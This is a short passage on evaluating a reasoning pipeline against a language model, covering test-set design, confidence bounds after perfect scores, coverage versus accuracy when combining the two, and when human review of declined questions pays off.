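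The test problems should include True, False and Unknown answers in similar numbers, and some should be larger than any used to develop the prompts. If the prompts were tuned on chains of up to 10 rules, the test could use chains of 20 and 40. It also helps to sample the problems in two different ways, since this revealed BERT's weakness in 2022, and to swap the nouns in some of them. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. After 25 correct answers out of 25, the true error rate could still be as high as 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. After 200 out of 200, it could be as high as 1.5 percent.

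Accuracy on the answered questions means little without coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Suppose the model alone answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 970 right, while the solver pipeline answers 700, all correctly, and declines 300. The two can be combined by using the pipeline's answer when there is one and the model's otherwise. If the model's 30 errors are spread evenly, 21 of them fall among the 700 questions that the pipeline answers, and the combination gets 991 right. If all 30 fall among the declined questions, the combination gets 970 right, the same as the model alone. An evaluation should therefore include how often the pipeline is right where the model is wrong, and the reverse.

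Whether to use the pipeline alone depends on how much an error costs relative to a human review. If a person reviews each of the 300 declined questions and always answers correctly, the pipeline avoids 30 errors but requires 300 reviews. Ignoring the difference in computing costs, it saves money if an error costs more than ten reviews, which is likely for a loan decision and unlikely for a trivia app.
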